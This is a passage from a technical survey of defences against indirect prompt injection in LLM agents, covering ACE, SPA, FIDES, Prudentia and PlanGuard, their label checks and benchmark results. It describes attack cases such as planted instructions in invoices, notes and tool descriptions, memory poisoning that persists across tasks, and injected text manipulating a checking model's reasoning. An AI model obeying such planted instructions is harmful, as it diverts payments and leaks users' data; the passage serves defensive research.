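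Because ACE may have to check every pair of abstract and installed apps, its cost grows quickly with the number of tools. With GPT-4.1, an average request cost $0.01 and took about 12 seconds with one tool, and cost $0.27 and took about 21 seconds with 26. IsolateGPT took 39 seconds with one tool and 127 with 13 in its own tests, but the two sets of tests differ, so this comparison is only rough.

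### Guessing what is installed

ACE's planner has to guess which apps exist, and a reasonable guess can be wrong. In one InjecAgent case, the user asked, "Find my future flight." The planner invented an app that searches for upcoming flights by origin, destination and date. The installed app searched the user's existing reservations, which was probably what the user wanted. The matching model classified the two descriptions as inconsistent, and no other app fitted, so the task failed. With access to the installed app's description, the planner would probably have interpreted the request correctly.

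A plan can also fail when it runs, even if the match is correct. In another case, the user asked for details of a file in Dropbox, and ACE found the right app. But the adapter looked for the file's size in the wrong part of the result, and the plan stopped with an error.

ACE can give its planner a short, trusted description of the environment and the kinds of actions available in it. The description must not include anything written by an app or its developer, so someone has to write it separately. Li and colleagues used the LangChain benchmark's instructions to write a description for each task, so ACE had this help when it was tested there. If a user keeps installing new apps, the description could soon be out of date.

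Later work suggests that the guessing problem is serious. Girrens and Wang gave SPA an optional mode that plans with abstract tools, and found that failures to match those tools to installed ones were the main limit on its performance. Like ACE, SPA stops when it finds no compatible tool.

Shi and colleagues' Tool-Guard is a reactive agent whose planner, unlike ACE's, can read the tool descriptions. Before each call, Tool-Guard checks whether the call serves the user's task and whether its inputs come from the request or from earlier results. If a call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate group. It then runs the planner twice to get the next action, once with each group's descriptions. For example, if a weather tool's description contains an instruction to send money, that text is no longer in the planner's input when the payment tool is available.

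Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate to a negligible level on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench without reducing utility, and used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Every tool remains available, so the planner does not have to guess which tools exist. But all the tools start in the same group, and Tool-Guard separates them only after its checks flag a suspicious call, so a malicious call that looks relevant to the task could get through. ACE instead keeps every tool description away from its planner from the start.

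ACE also puts a heavy burden on its users, who must state how sensitive each request is and label the information sources ACE uses. If a user forgets to mark the bank details as financial, the label check will not detect a plan that emails them. In SPA, whoever deploys the agent sets the policies, which relieves the user but still depends on someone getting the labels right.

Finally, ACE handles only one request at a time. A user who has just had a document summarized can't then ask it to email "that summary" to a colleague, because ACE has no way to carry the result into a new plan. If ACE showed the planner the earlier summary, any injection in it would reach the planner too. SPA addresses this by storing each result with its label and showing later planners only a description of what the result is.

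## SPA: plans in a small language that can be checked before they run

SPA, which Girrens and Wang introduced in August 2026, addresses two of ACE's limits. ACE's Python plans are hard to analyse fully, and one request can't build on another. SPA's planner writes each plan in a small language made for the purpose, and a checker follows trust and confidentiality labels through the whole plan before the first tool runs. SPA also saves results with their labels, so the same restrictions apply when a later request uses them.

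Purpose-built plan formats existed before SPA. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* describes f-Secure, in which each step of a plan has five fields: a number, a plain-language instruction, the tool or model that carries it out, the input and the expected output. An input can refer to an earlier result by its step number, so the planner doesn't need to see the result. But f-Secure's planner adds steps as it goes, so there is no complete plan to check at the start.

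In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer proposed that the model write a complete workflow in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and that software check it against rules before running it. One of his rules forbids putting content from fetched emails in the body of a message to an outside address. Checking the workflow in advance avoids refusals partway through a run, which can happen with CaMeL.

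### Four aims and six kinds of step

SPA's plans are also in JSON. Girrens and Wang had four aims for the language:

- **Verifiability:** a checker can work out where data goes without running the plan.
- **Reliable generation:** the planner can consistently write valid plans, which favours a few step types with a uniform structure.
- **Expressiveness:** the language covers common agent work, such as reading, extracting, branching and acting.
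- **Reuse:** each result has a description that a later planner can recognise.

There are six step types:

- `retrieve` loads a result saved from an earlier request.
- `tool` calls a tool, and is the only step that can affect the outside world.
- `q-llm` gives data and a question to a quarantined model, which must answer in a set format.
- `display` shows something to the user.
- `condition` tests a value and runs one of two branches.
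- `loop` repeats some steps for each item in a collection.

### Following labels through a plan

Suppose a user asks, "Check the notes from our last meeting. If John asked for the budget, email john.doe@company.com to say it will arrive on Friday." Without the descriptions and the answer format, the plan might be:

```
{"steps": [
  {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "read_notes",
   "inputs": {"meeting": "last"}, "output": "notes"},

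  {"type": "q-llm", "inputs": {"var": "notes"},
   "prompt": "Did John ask for the budget?",
   "output": "answer"},

  {"type": "condition",
   "predicate": {"op": "eq",
     "left": {"attr": {"var": "answer", "path": ["asked"]}},
     "right": true},
   "true_branch": [
     {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "send_email",
      "inputs": {"to": "john.doe@company.com",
                 "body": "The budget will arrive on Friday."},
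      "output": "receipt"}],
   "false_branch": []}
]}
```

The plan reads the notes, and the quarantined model sets `asked` to true or false. If `asked` is true, the plan sends an email whose address and text both come from the user's request.

The checker gives every value a label (c, t), where c is its level of confidentiality and t its level of trust. As before, combined values take the more restrictive label, here written as

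(c₁, t₁) ⊔ (c₂, t₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(t₁, t₂)).

Each tool has a maximum confidentiality C and a minimum trust T for its inputs. For each call, the checker combines the labels of all the inputs with the label of any condition or loop that surrounds the call. It allows the call only if the combined label satisfies

c ≤ C and t ≥ T.

The label on the tool's result joins this combined label with a label for the tool's own data. A tool that reads shared notes therefore returns untrusted data even when its inputs are trusted.

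Suppose the deployer, who sets up the agent, marks the notes as secret and untrusted because colleagues can edit them. Both tools may receive secret data but require trusted inputs. The checker then works through the plan as follows:

| Step | Label going in | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notes | public, trusted | trusted | `notes` is secret, untrusted |
| Extract the answer | secret, untrusted | none | `answer` is secret, untrusted |
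| Test the answer | secret, untrusted | none | both branches become secret, untrusted |
| Send the email | secret, untrusted | trusted | plan rejected |

SPA rejects the plan before it opens the notes. The user supplied the address and the text, but anyone who could edit the notes could decide whether the email was sent. This rule is stricter than control-flow integrity, which lets untrusted content choose between branches already in the plan.

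If the user were the only one who could edit the notes, the deployer could mark them as trusted and the plan would pass. But it would still fail if the email tool could receive only public data, because the email's arrival would reveal something about the secret notes.

SPA has no endorsement step, so even a yes or no from the quarantined model stays untrusted. The trust requirement also applies to the whole call, so one untrusted argument blocks it. For email, the deployer must therefore either block every email containing a schedule from a calendar that strangers can add to, or allow emails to the false address in the meeting notes.

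Setting a separate requirement for each argument would avoid this choice, and Girrens and Wang suggest it as future work. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a similar system. Recipients, amounts and other arguments that decide whom or what an action affects must match values in the user's request, unless the user confirms them. Message text can come from anywhere, so the false three o'clock meeting would still reach John, as it would with CaMeL. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attacked AgentDojo runs across 15 models, most of them small.

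A plan must be complete before all of it can be checked in advance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work on specification and verification, found no study in its sample that guarantees safety in advance for plans that an agent assembles as it runs. SPA avoids this problem by fixing the plan before running it. Girrens and Wang define a safe plan and give the checking procedure, but they do not prove that the procedure catches every forbidden flow.

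### What the plans cannot compute

A condition in SPA can compare two values, test whether a collection contains an item, or test whether a value exists. A tool argument can be a fixed value, all or part of an earlier result, or a list or object made from these. Neither conditions nor arguments can contain arithmetic, text templates or functions, so the checker can find all the data a step uses by looking at the variables named in it. If a plan could contain arbitrary code, the checker would have to analyse that code too, which is the difficulty ACE has with Python.

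This makes some ordinary requests awkward to express. To pay John half of a bill, the planner has to find a tool that can divide or use the quarantined model to do the arithmetic. Conditions have no "and" or "or", so "email John if the meeting has moved or been cancelled" needs one condition inside another, with the email step written twice. A value created inside a branch also disappears when the branch ends, so a plan that looks for an address in the contact list and then in the notes has to repeat the email step for each.

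Loops have a similar restriction, because nothing created in one pass is available in the next or after the loop. Suppose a tool opens one file at a time and the number of files is unknown when the plan is written. The plan can summarize each file separately, but it can't combine the summaries into one. A plan also can't keep checking a mailbox until a reply arrives, because a loop can only go through an existing collection.

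There is only indirect evidence that the small language makes plans easier to write. On 8 of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested, more than 15% of CaMeL's final programs could not run, even after up to ten rounds of repair. On the worst model, 68% could not run. With SPA's label check off, about 81% of runs with GPT-5.4 nano reached execution, and invalid plans probably account for most of the rest. These results are hard to compare because the models differ and SPA's planner gets only one attempt. A simple format can also fail on tasks that a program could handle. CapLite's plans can't loop or branch on data, and on two models that wrote programs reliably, CaMeL completed 12.2 and 13.5 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite did.

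If a plan is invalid or fails the label check, SPA ends the request. Girrens and Wang don't return the error to the planner because it could then keep revising an unsafe plan until one passes. *Soteria* (2026), which also combines formal checks with a planner, blocks a forbidden call, returns an error listing the available actions and lets the model try again. SPA's strictness seems unnecessary for formatting mistakes, since the check happens before any tool has returned untrusted content. An accepted plan can also fail partway through, because SPA stops when a tool fails or returns data in the wrong format, and stopping doesn't undo emails it has already sent.

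### How an attack can outlast a request

Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and save the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The instruction can change Tuesday's plan if the planner reads the saved invoice. Even if the planner never reads it, the attacker still gets the money if the plan sends payment to the account listed on the invoice.

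Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how often a single malicious tool result affects later tasks. They ran series of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, and inserted a malicious instruction into one tool result in the first task. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task in 15 to 46% of series. When an automated search adapted the instruction's wording to each memory system, the range rose to 30 to 71%. The agent sometimes saved the instruction again in later tasks, so deleting the original entry might not be enough.

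The attacks were weaker when the memory was fuller. With about 50 ordinary conversations already stored, no attack reached a later task in Letta, though the other four systems remained vulnerable. Getting an assistant to save false information can be easy. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant false memories about the user, and GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of cases.

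### Saving a result without showing it to the planner

After each successful request, SPA saves the value of every result from a tool or the quarantined model, along with its label and a description. The description gives the data's format, why the planner needed it, what it represents and which request produced it. Later planners receive only the description. The planner writes its explanations before any tool runs, so the text of the invoice can't affect them.

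On Tuesday, the planner might find a description of an Acme invoice with an amount and a payment account. It writes a `retrieve` step to load the invoice and a `tool` step to pay it. The checker restores the invoice's untrusted label and, if payments require trusted inputs, rejects the plan. This prevents a payment to the attacker's account, but it would also block payment of a genuine invoice. The user could type the account number into a new request, which SPA would trust, but if they copied the number from the false invoice, the payment would go to the attacker.

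*PerMIT* (2026) builds such a decision into the memory system. Its planner can't see untrusted values either, but the system can show the user the exact text and save a trusted copy if the user accepts it. Protection then depends on whether the user notices the wrong account number. *MemLineage* (2026) protects the labels with digital signatures, so an attacker who gains access to the memory can't change an untrusted entry to trusted undetected.

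SPA keeps labels on results in its own store, but data can leave the store and return. If the agent writes the invoice details to a file and reads them a week later, their label depends on how the deployer has labelled the file tool. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the privacy side of this problem with a system that logs the private data an agent has sent to each outside service. The system can then identify a passport number returned by an airline as still private. But it protects only confidentiality, so it wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong account.

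### Results with one request and with several

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on a later version of AgentDojo with the same 97 user tasks and 949 combinations of task and attack. The injected text named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. GPT-5.4 nano served as both planner and quarantined model.

They also made AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each task into two to five requests, with later requests depending on earlier results. In one case, the user first asks about a networking event in the calendar and then for the invitees' email addresses. The table gives utility without an attack, then the attack success rate. "Installed tools" means the planner reads the tools' descriptions, and "abstract tools" means it invents tools as ACE does.

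| Planner and label check | AgentDojo | AgentDojo-MQ |
|---|---|---|
| Installed tools, check off | 53.0%, 0.4% | 62.5%, 0.3% |
| Installed tools, check on | 29.0%, 0.0% | 35.3%, 0.2% |
| Abstract tools, check off | 14.1%, 0.0% | 12.6%, 0.0% |
| Abstract tools, check on | 6.7%, 0.0% | 9.7%, 0.0% |

A fixed plan alone stopped nearly all the attacks. With installed tools and no label check, four attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. All four involved the same banking task, in which the quarantined model's output reached sensitive tools and led to three unauthorized transfers and a password change. The label check stopped all four but lowered utility by 24 percentage points. It rejected about 53% of plans, mostly because they used untrusted tool results in calls that required trusted inputs. Two of the successes recorded on AgentDojo-MQ with the check on were travel cases in which SPA had rejected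 the plan, so they look like scoring errors.

With abstract tools, about three quarters of runs failed because SPA couldn't match an invented tool to an installed one. Even the low utility scores for this mode overstate how well it worked, since its 31% on banking came from five tasks that AgentDojo marks as complete even if the agent does nothing.

Hiding saved values from the planner did much less damage. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had saved, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time with the label check off and 89.9% with it on. Letting the planner see the values raised utility on AgentDojo-MQ only from 62.5% to 65.9%, and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack was not designed to exploit memory. Yang and colleagues' adapted attacks would be a harder test.

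Girrens and Wang did not run an undefended agent or another defence, so it is unclear how much of the lost utility comes from fixing the plan in advance and how much from using a small model. They also give no figures for tokens, time or money. SPA calls its planner once per request, which should help keep all three low. CapLite, which also plans once in a fixed format, used 17,100 tokens per task on average, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent and 93,700 for CaMeL.

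### What SPA takes on trust

SPA assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the deployer has set the labels and tool requirements correctly. Girrens and Wang do not address attacks in the request itself, model failures that don't involve information flow, or side channels (indirect leaks, such as through timing) below the software SPA relies on.

SPA's threat model includes malicious tool descriptions, but only the mode with abstract tools keeps those descriptions away from the planner. With installed tools, a description might cause the planner to write an attacker's address into the plan. SPA gives every fixed value in a plan the same label as the user's request, so the checker would treat that address as trusted.

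## FIDES: planning step by step with labelled data

CaMeL, ACE and SPA write the plan before they read any data, so they can handle an unexpected result only if the planner allowed for it. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2025, keeps the reactive loop, so its planner can use some information from each result to choose the next step. Because it has no complete plan to check in advance, FIDES hides any result that would make the planner's context less trusted and checks labels before each call that has consequences.

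### Hiding only what would lower trust

The planner's context starts out trusted because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the context's label. If the part's label is no more restrictive, FIDES adds the part to the context unchanged. Otherwise, it stores the part in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name, as in Willison's two-model pattern.

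Suppose a mailbox search returns two emails. The mail server can verify who sent them and when they arrived, so a deployer might label those fields as trusted and the subject and body as untrusted. The planner then receives two senders, two dates, and four variable names in place of the subjects and bodies. It can use these to confirm that the search worked and choose which email to use. In Willison's version, the planner would receive only confirmation that the search had finished.

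Before a call runs, FIDES replaces each variable name with the variable's contents, which keep their own label. The call then has one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for each argument. A policy can therefore set different trust requirements for these parts, whereas SPA applies a single requirement to the whole call. For an email, the policy can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. The assistant could then send John a schedule that includes a stranger's invitation, but it couldn't send the schedule to an address taken from the meeting notes.

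If a call breaks a policy, FIDES blocks it and reports this to the planner, which can try something else. SPA would instead end the request.

### Releasing a yes or no

Sometimes the planner needs information from a hidden text to choose its next action. FIDES gives it two tools for this. The first, `inspect`, copies a variable and its label into the planner's context. If the planner inspects an untrusted email, its context becomes untrusted, and policies block most later calls that have consequences.

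The other tool, `query_llm`, sends a quarantined model a question about some variables and stores the answer in a new variable. The planner can require the answer to take a set form, such as yes or no. Constrained decoding enforces this form by letting the model generate only tokens that fit it.

FIDES adds the form to the answer's label and ranks forms by how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ one item from a fixed list ⊑ free text

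⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted free text, which amounts to endorsing the answer.

One of Costa and colleagues' examples is a request to read the top three emails and, if one of them asks for a meeting, create the calendar event. The planner proceeds as follows:

| Call | What the planner sees | Label on its context afterwards |
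|---|---|---|
| Read three emails | `#read_emails_0` | trusted |
| Ask the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request | `#query_llm_0` | trusted |
| Inspect `#query_llm_0` | true | untrusted, yes or no |
| Ask the quarantined model for the event's details | `#query_llm_1` | untrusted, yes or no |
| Create an event from `#query_llm_1` | confirmation | untrusted, yes or no |

The planner's context shows that there is a meeting request but never includes the emails or the event's details. The policy allows the last call because the only untrusted information in that context is a yes or no. If the context included the emails themselves, it would contain untrusted free text, and the policy would block the call.

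SPA has no such endorsement, so it would reject a plan for this request if creating an event required trusted inputs. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a design with a similar release rule. For example, its quarantined agent can pass the planner a choice from a fixed list, but never free text.

### When the one bit is wrong

A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so an attacker can't use it to tell the planner to forward the inbox. But the attacker can still decide which answer the planner gets. In another of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. Someone who can post false reviews, or hide an instruction in one, might turn a no into a yes. The agent would then book a bad hotel while taking only steps the user had asked for.

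The harm depends on what the answer controls. Costa and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model could also choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. If the planner acts on that choice, an attacker who wants an email forwarded only needs to get the model to choose that task.

FIDES also gives ten yes-or-no answers the same label as one, even though ten answers have 1,024 possible combinations, because combining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label. A policy that accepts one such answer because it carries only one bit would therefore accept all ten. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether an answer accepted this way was harmless or a real leak.

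FIDES also doesn't prevent every leak of secret data. Costa and colleagues prove that labels can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data does not flow directly into anything an outsider can observe. But an outsider may still be able to infer secrets from the agent's choice of calls. SPA's check can catch such leaks, as in the budget email example. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because, once the agent had read anything secret, a stronger property would in effect ban every call an outsider might observe.

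### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with injected text that named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended reactive agent. Hiding untrusted results reduced this to 21, even without policies. The remaining attacks succeeded because the planner could still inspect a hidden text and then act on it. With policies on, the benchmark recorded three successes. Costa and colleagues checked these by hand and counted none as real injections. In some such cases, the benchmark had counted a call that the policy blocked.

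The zero is limited evidence of how secure FIDES would be in real use. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and a real deployer has no such list. Their policies also checked whether the decision to make a call was trusted, but ignored the trust labels on its arguments. These policies would therefore allow an email to the false address in the meeting notes or a payment to the account on a false invoice, as long as the planner didn't inspect the hidden text. FIDES can express a stricter policy, but this test did not measure how many tasks it would block.

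The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent, no defence | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Reactive agent with labels and policies | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

On average across the four environments, labels and policies lowered the reactive agent's performance by about 40 percentage points, and FIDES recovered about 16 of them. With GPT-4o it recovered only 8, partly because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. The policies cause most of the remaining loss. With policies off, FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 points of the undefended agent.

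Travel was the exception. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked, so hiding results helped little and made the tasks harder.

Costa and colleagues classify a task as data-dependent if the right actions depend on what the tools return. Only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so the policies were working as intended when they blocked the agent.

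Releasing a yes or no through constrained decoding might have helped with some data-dependent tasks, but Costa and colleagues left it out of the evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The evaluation therefore doesn't test the most distinctive part of FIDES.

Garby and colleagues tested endorsement in a different agent, Randori, which writes a program and tries it out on artificial data before running it on real data. The program can endorse untrusted values, but the planner has to choose which ones before it sees any real data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 and 26. These runs covered only 16 tasks, so chance could account for some of the difference.

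Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs with endorsement allowed. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues report that Randori blocks this attack when endorsement isn't allowed, but then it can't do what the user asked either.

### Counting requests for approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that utility figures like those above are unfair to enforced policies. They note that agents in use often ask a person before doing anything consequential. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, can read without permission but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. Benchmarks ignore these requests. They count a defended agent's blocked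 call as a failure, but let an undefended agent make any number of consequential calls without approval.

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of autonomy. Let n be the number of tasks and vᵢ the number of times the agent needs a person's permission during task i. The task completion rate with at most k requests is

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes entirely on its own, and TCR@∞ is ordinary utility. The other measure, human-in-the-loop load, is the sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks.

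### Endorsing data or approving calls

Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES designed to avoid unnecessary requests. FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies, so the planner may inspect text it doesn't need, which can cause later calls to be blocked. Prudentia gives its planner each tool's policy and the label on the planner's own context. Before inspecting a variable, the planner must write down why this is necessary and which calls it expects to make afterwards.

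The planner can then ask the user to endorse the text. If the user does, the planner's context stays trusted. The planner can also read the text without endorsement, but its context then becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each later call that requires trust.

If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need such a call, endorsing the email takes one request instead of the ten needed to approve each call. Prudentia instructs the planner to ask for endorsement if it expects to make more than one such call, and otherwise to read the text without endorsement.

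Sometimes the planner needs neither. In one run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link. The planner read the calendar and an email without endorsement because it only had to show the results to the user. The run needed no requests, but a fraudulent email could have supplied a false link in the same way.

Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for releasing secrets. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to share private information depends heavily on the situation, so the user should decide for each call.

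They tested Prudentia on AgentDojo against three other agents. The basic agent is reactive and asks for approval before every consequential call. The other two, a labelled version of the basic agent and FIDES itself, ask only when a call breaks a policy. With GPT-5, the averages over five runs were:

| Agent | Completed with no requests | Completed with any number | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
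| Basic agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Labels alone reduced the number of requests by about a fifth without changing utility. Prudentia made about one request for every eleven tasks it completed, while the basic agent made about three for every four. With at most one request per task, Prudentia completed 79.5% of the tasks.

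The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures. It completed 42.5% of tasks without a request, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and made 23.8 requests, compared with 7.8. With the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, Prudentia completed more tasks without a request than FIDES and made fewer requests, though on o3-mini the difference in requests was small.

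With each of four models, Prudentia needed no requests on WASP and no attack diverted it. The basic agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 requests per task, and attacks diverted it in 15 to 61% of cases. But the user's only tasks in WASP are to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never has to read what strangers have written, and hiding all untrusted content from it has almost no drawback.

### How much fewer requests are worth

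Kolluri and colleagues are right that completion rates alone leave out a benefit of enforced policies. If a company would otherwise have an employee approve every payment and email, an agent that can show that most of them are safe saves work and may reduce approval fatigue. But if a user would have let the agent run without approvals, the policies save no interruptions and still reduce utility.

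The measurements are also indirect, because no people took part. Kolluri and colleagues ran the agents without attacks, counted the calls that would have needed permission and assumed that a person would always give it. They left failed tasks out of the total because a user would probably have stopped the agent. But in most failed runs the agent repeatedly attempted calls that broke a policy, so a real user would see at least some of the permission requests. Leaving out failed tasks also makes an agent look better when it fails at the tasks that need the most approvals.

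Counting every request to the user equally favours endorsement. A user approving one call has to check only one action, but a user endorsing the email with the to-do list has to read all of it and notice whether a stranger has added an eleventh item. If the user misses that item, the planner can act on it without asking again. Approving each call separately is more tedious, but it would show the user the unwanted action.

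The AgentDojo policies were the same as in the FIDES evaluation, so they ignored the trust labels on arguments. Checking the trust labels of recipients and account numbers would probably increase the number of requests for human approval. Human approval can also catch mistakes unrelated to attacks, such as a planner misreading the user's request. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels can replace approval only as a defence against attacks.

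The extra planning also costs money. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that, on GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as the basic agent with labels, depending on the environment, and Prudentia cost 3.8 to 10.3 times as much, or roughly 4 to 6 cents per task. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

### Labels in Microsoft's agent tools

Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, the toolkit hides untrusted results and uses a quarantined model to process them. Developers can choose whether a call that breaks a policy fails or goes to a person for approval.

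Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a more limited experiment in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users have to switch the feature on, and it covers only some of the tools that connect the agent to GitHub. The post lists constrained decoding among the ideas still to be explored. Both releases go further than the Sophos practitioner's account of the market suggests, but neither is a finished product with the protection on by default.

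FIDES can adapt more than a fixed plan allows. If a trusted staff directory shows that John has left the company, the planner can look up his successor. But FIDES depends on labels being right at every step. Nobody can review the whole plan beforehand, and a policy may block a call after earlier ones have taken effect. Even a planner given the policies can't avoid every such block, because a result's label isn't available until the tool returns the result.

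Labels can also block harmless actions. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send Marco the figures without asking Alex. It also can't send him a reply that omits them, because the label depends on what the agent has read, not what it writes. Hiding Priya's email in a variable would avoid this, but in the AgentDojo tests FIDES hid data only to keep the agent's context trusted.

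Someone also has to supply the labels. To add an outside server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels the results, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft warns that Agent Framework treats a tool without labels as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads meeting notes, the planner will see the notes in full, and FIDES will treat any instruction in them as trusted.

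## PlanGuard, DRIFT and Kaer: when execution departs from the plan

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book me on the 9 a.m. flight from Paris to London on Friday." The plan is a single call to book that flight, but the airline's system replies that the flight is full. A reactive agent would search for another flight and perhaps book it, while an agent with a fixed plan would stop.

The plan included neither the search nor the second booking, and an outside message prompted both. The flight may really be full, but an attacker may have written the message to move the user to a more expensive flight, or added a request for the user's passport number.

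PlanGuard, DRIFT and Kaer all write a plan from trusted input, but they respond differently when the agent needs something outside that plan. PlanGuard rejects any call to a tool that isn't in the plan. DRIFT uses a model to judge whether the call serves the user's request. Kaer repairs the plan, and its planner receives only the type of problem that occurred, from a short predefined list.

### Why plans and permissions may have to change

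Xiang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent needs to replan, because even harmless surprises can break a fixed plan. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has retired the web address in the plan. The agent could look up the new address, but if it can't change its plan, it can only repeat the failed call.

The planner could add a branch for a full flight, but it can't list every possible failure. For example, when an agent fixes a program that fails its tests, each repair changes what fails next.

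Permissions may need to change along with the plan. An agent investigating a crash may find that the evidence is in a log it has no permission to read. A fixed policy can also be too strict for one request and too loose for another. It may block a genuine invoice, for example. CaMeL's payment policy for AgentDojo is too loose in some cases because it checks the source of the recipient but not the source of the amount. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the policy would accept a price from a web page that an attacker had altered.

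Letting outside information change the plan gives attackers a new opportunity. Xiang and colleagues accept that the result won't be perfectly secure. Their goal is weaker than control-flow integrity: they want easy attacks to fail and successful ones to require a lot of knowledge and money.

### PlanGuard: rejecting calls to other tools

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, left a reactive agent in place and gave a separate planner the user's request and the tool definitions. The planner writes a reference set, which lists the actions the request needs. For the flight, the set might contain only this:

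```
book_flight(from="Paris", to="London", day="Friday", time="09:00")
```

The agent then works as usual, but PlanGuard intercepts each call and compares it with the set:

- If the tool and all its arguments match an entry exactly, the call runs.
- If the tool isn't in the set, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a model decides.

If the 9 a.m. flight is full, PlanGuard blocks a search for other flights because the planner didn't list the search tool. If the agent instead tries to book the 11 a.m. flight, the booking tool is on the list but the time differs from the plan, so PlanGuard uses the model to decide whether to allow the booking.

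Gong and Deng added the model because two models often write the same argument differently, for example as "last_week" and "lastweek". With the rule check alone, PlanGuard raised false alarms in 27% of the direct-harm cases and 38% of the data-theft cases in InjecAgent. Adding the model reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

The planner never sees untrusted content, but the model that checks changed arguments does not have the same isolation. Its decision is

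V(I, S, a, r) → true or false,

where I is the user's request, S is the reference set, a is the proposed action and r is the reasoning the agent wrote before proposing it. The agent may have written r after reading an attacker's text.

If the airline's message adds that the passenger has already agreed to move to the 11 a.m. business-class flight, the agent may repeat this as a fact in its reasoning. The checking model would then read a plausible explanation for the new time and fare. Gong and Deng's check is therefore open to the same criticism they make of an earlier defence, that hostile text that takes over a model can probably manipulate its reasoning too.

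PlanGuard considers an attacker who hides instructions in a call's arguments, and argues that dates, currencies and similar formats leave little room for such text. But the reasoning r is free text, which those formats don't restrict. PlanGuard could withhold r from the checking model, but the model would then have less information to tell a sensible change from an attack.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2. To make the agent easier to attack, they instructed it to obey any command in a tool's result. Attacks succeeded in 56.9% of direct-harm cases and 88.7% of data-theft cases without a defence, and in none with PlanGuard.

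The rule check alone also stopped every attack, as a fixed plan usually can on InjecAgent, so the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that the model can detect maliciously changed arguments. The false alarm rates are based on only InjecAgent's 17 user requests.

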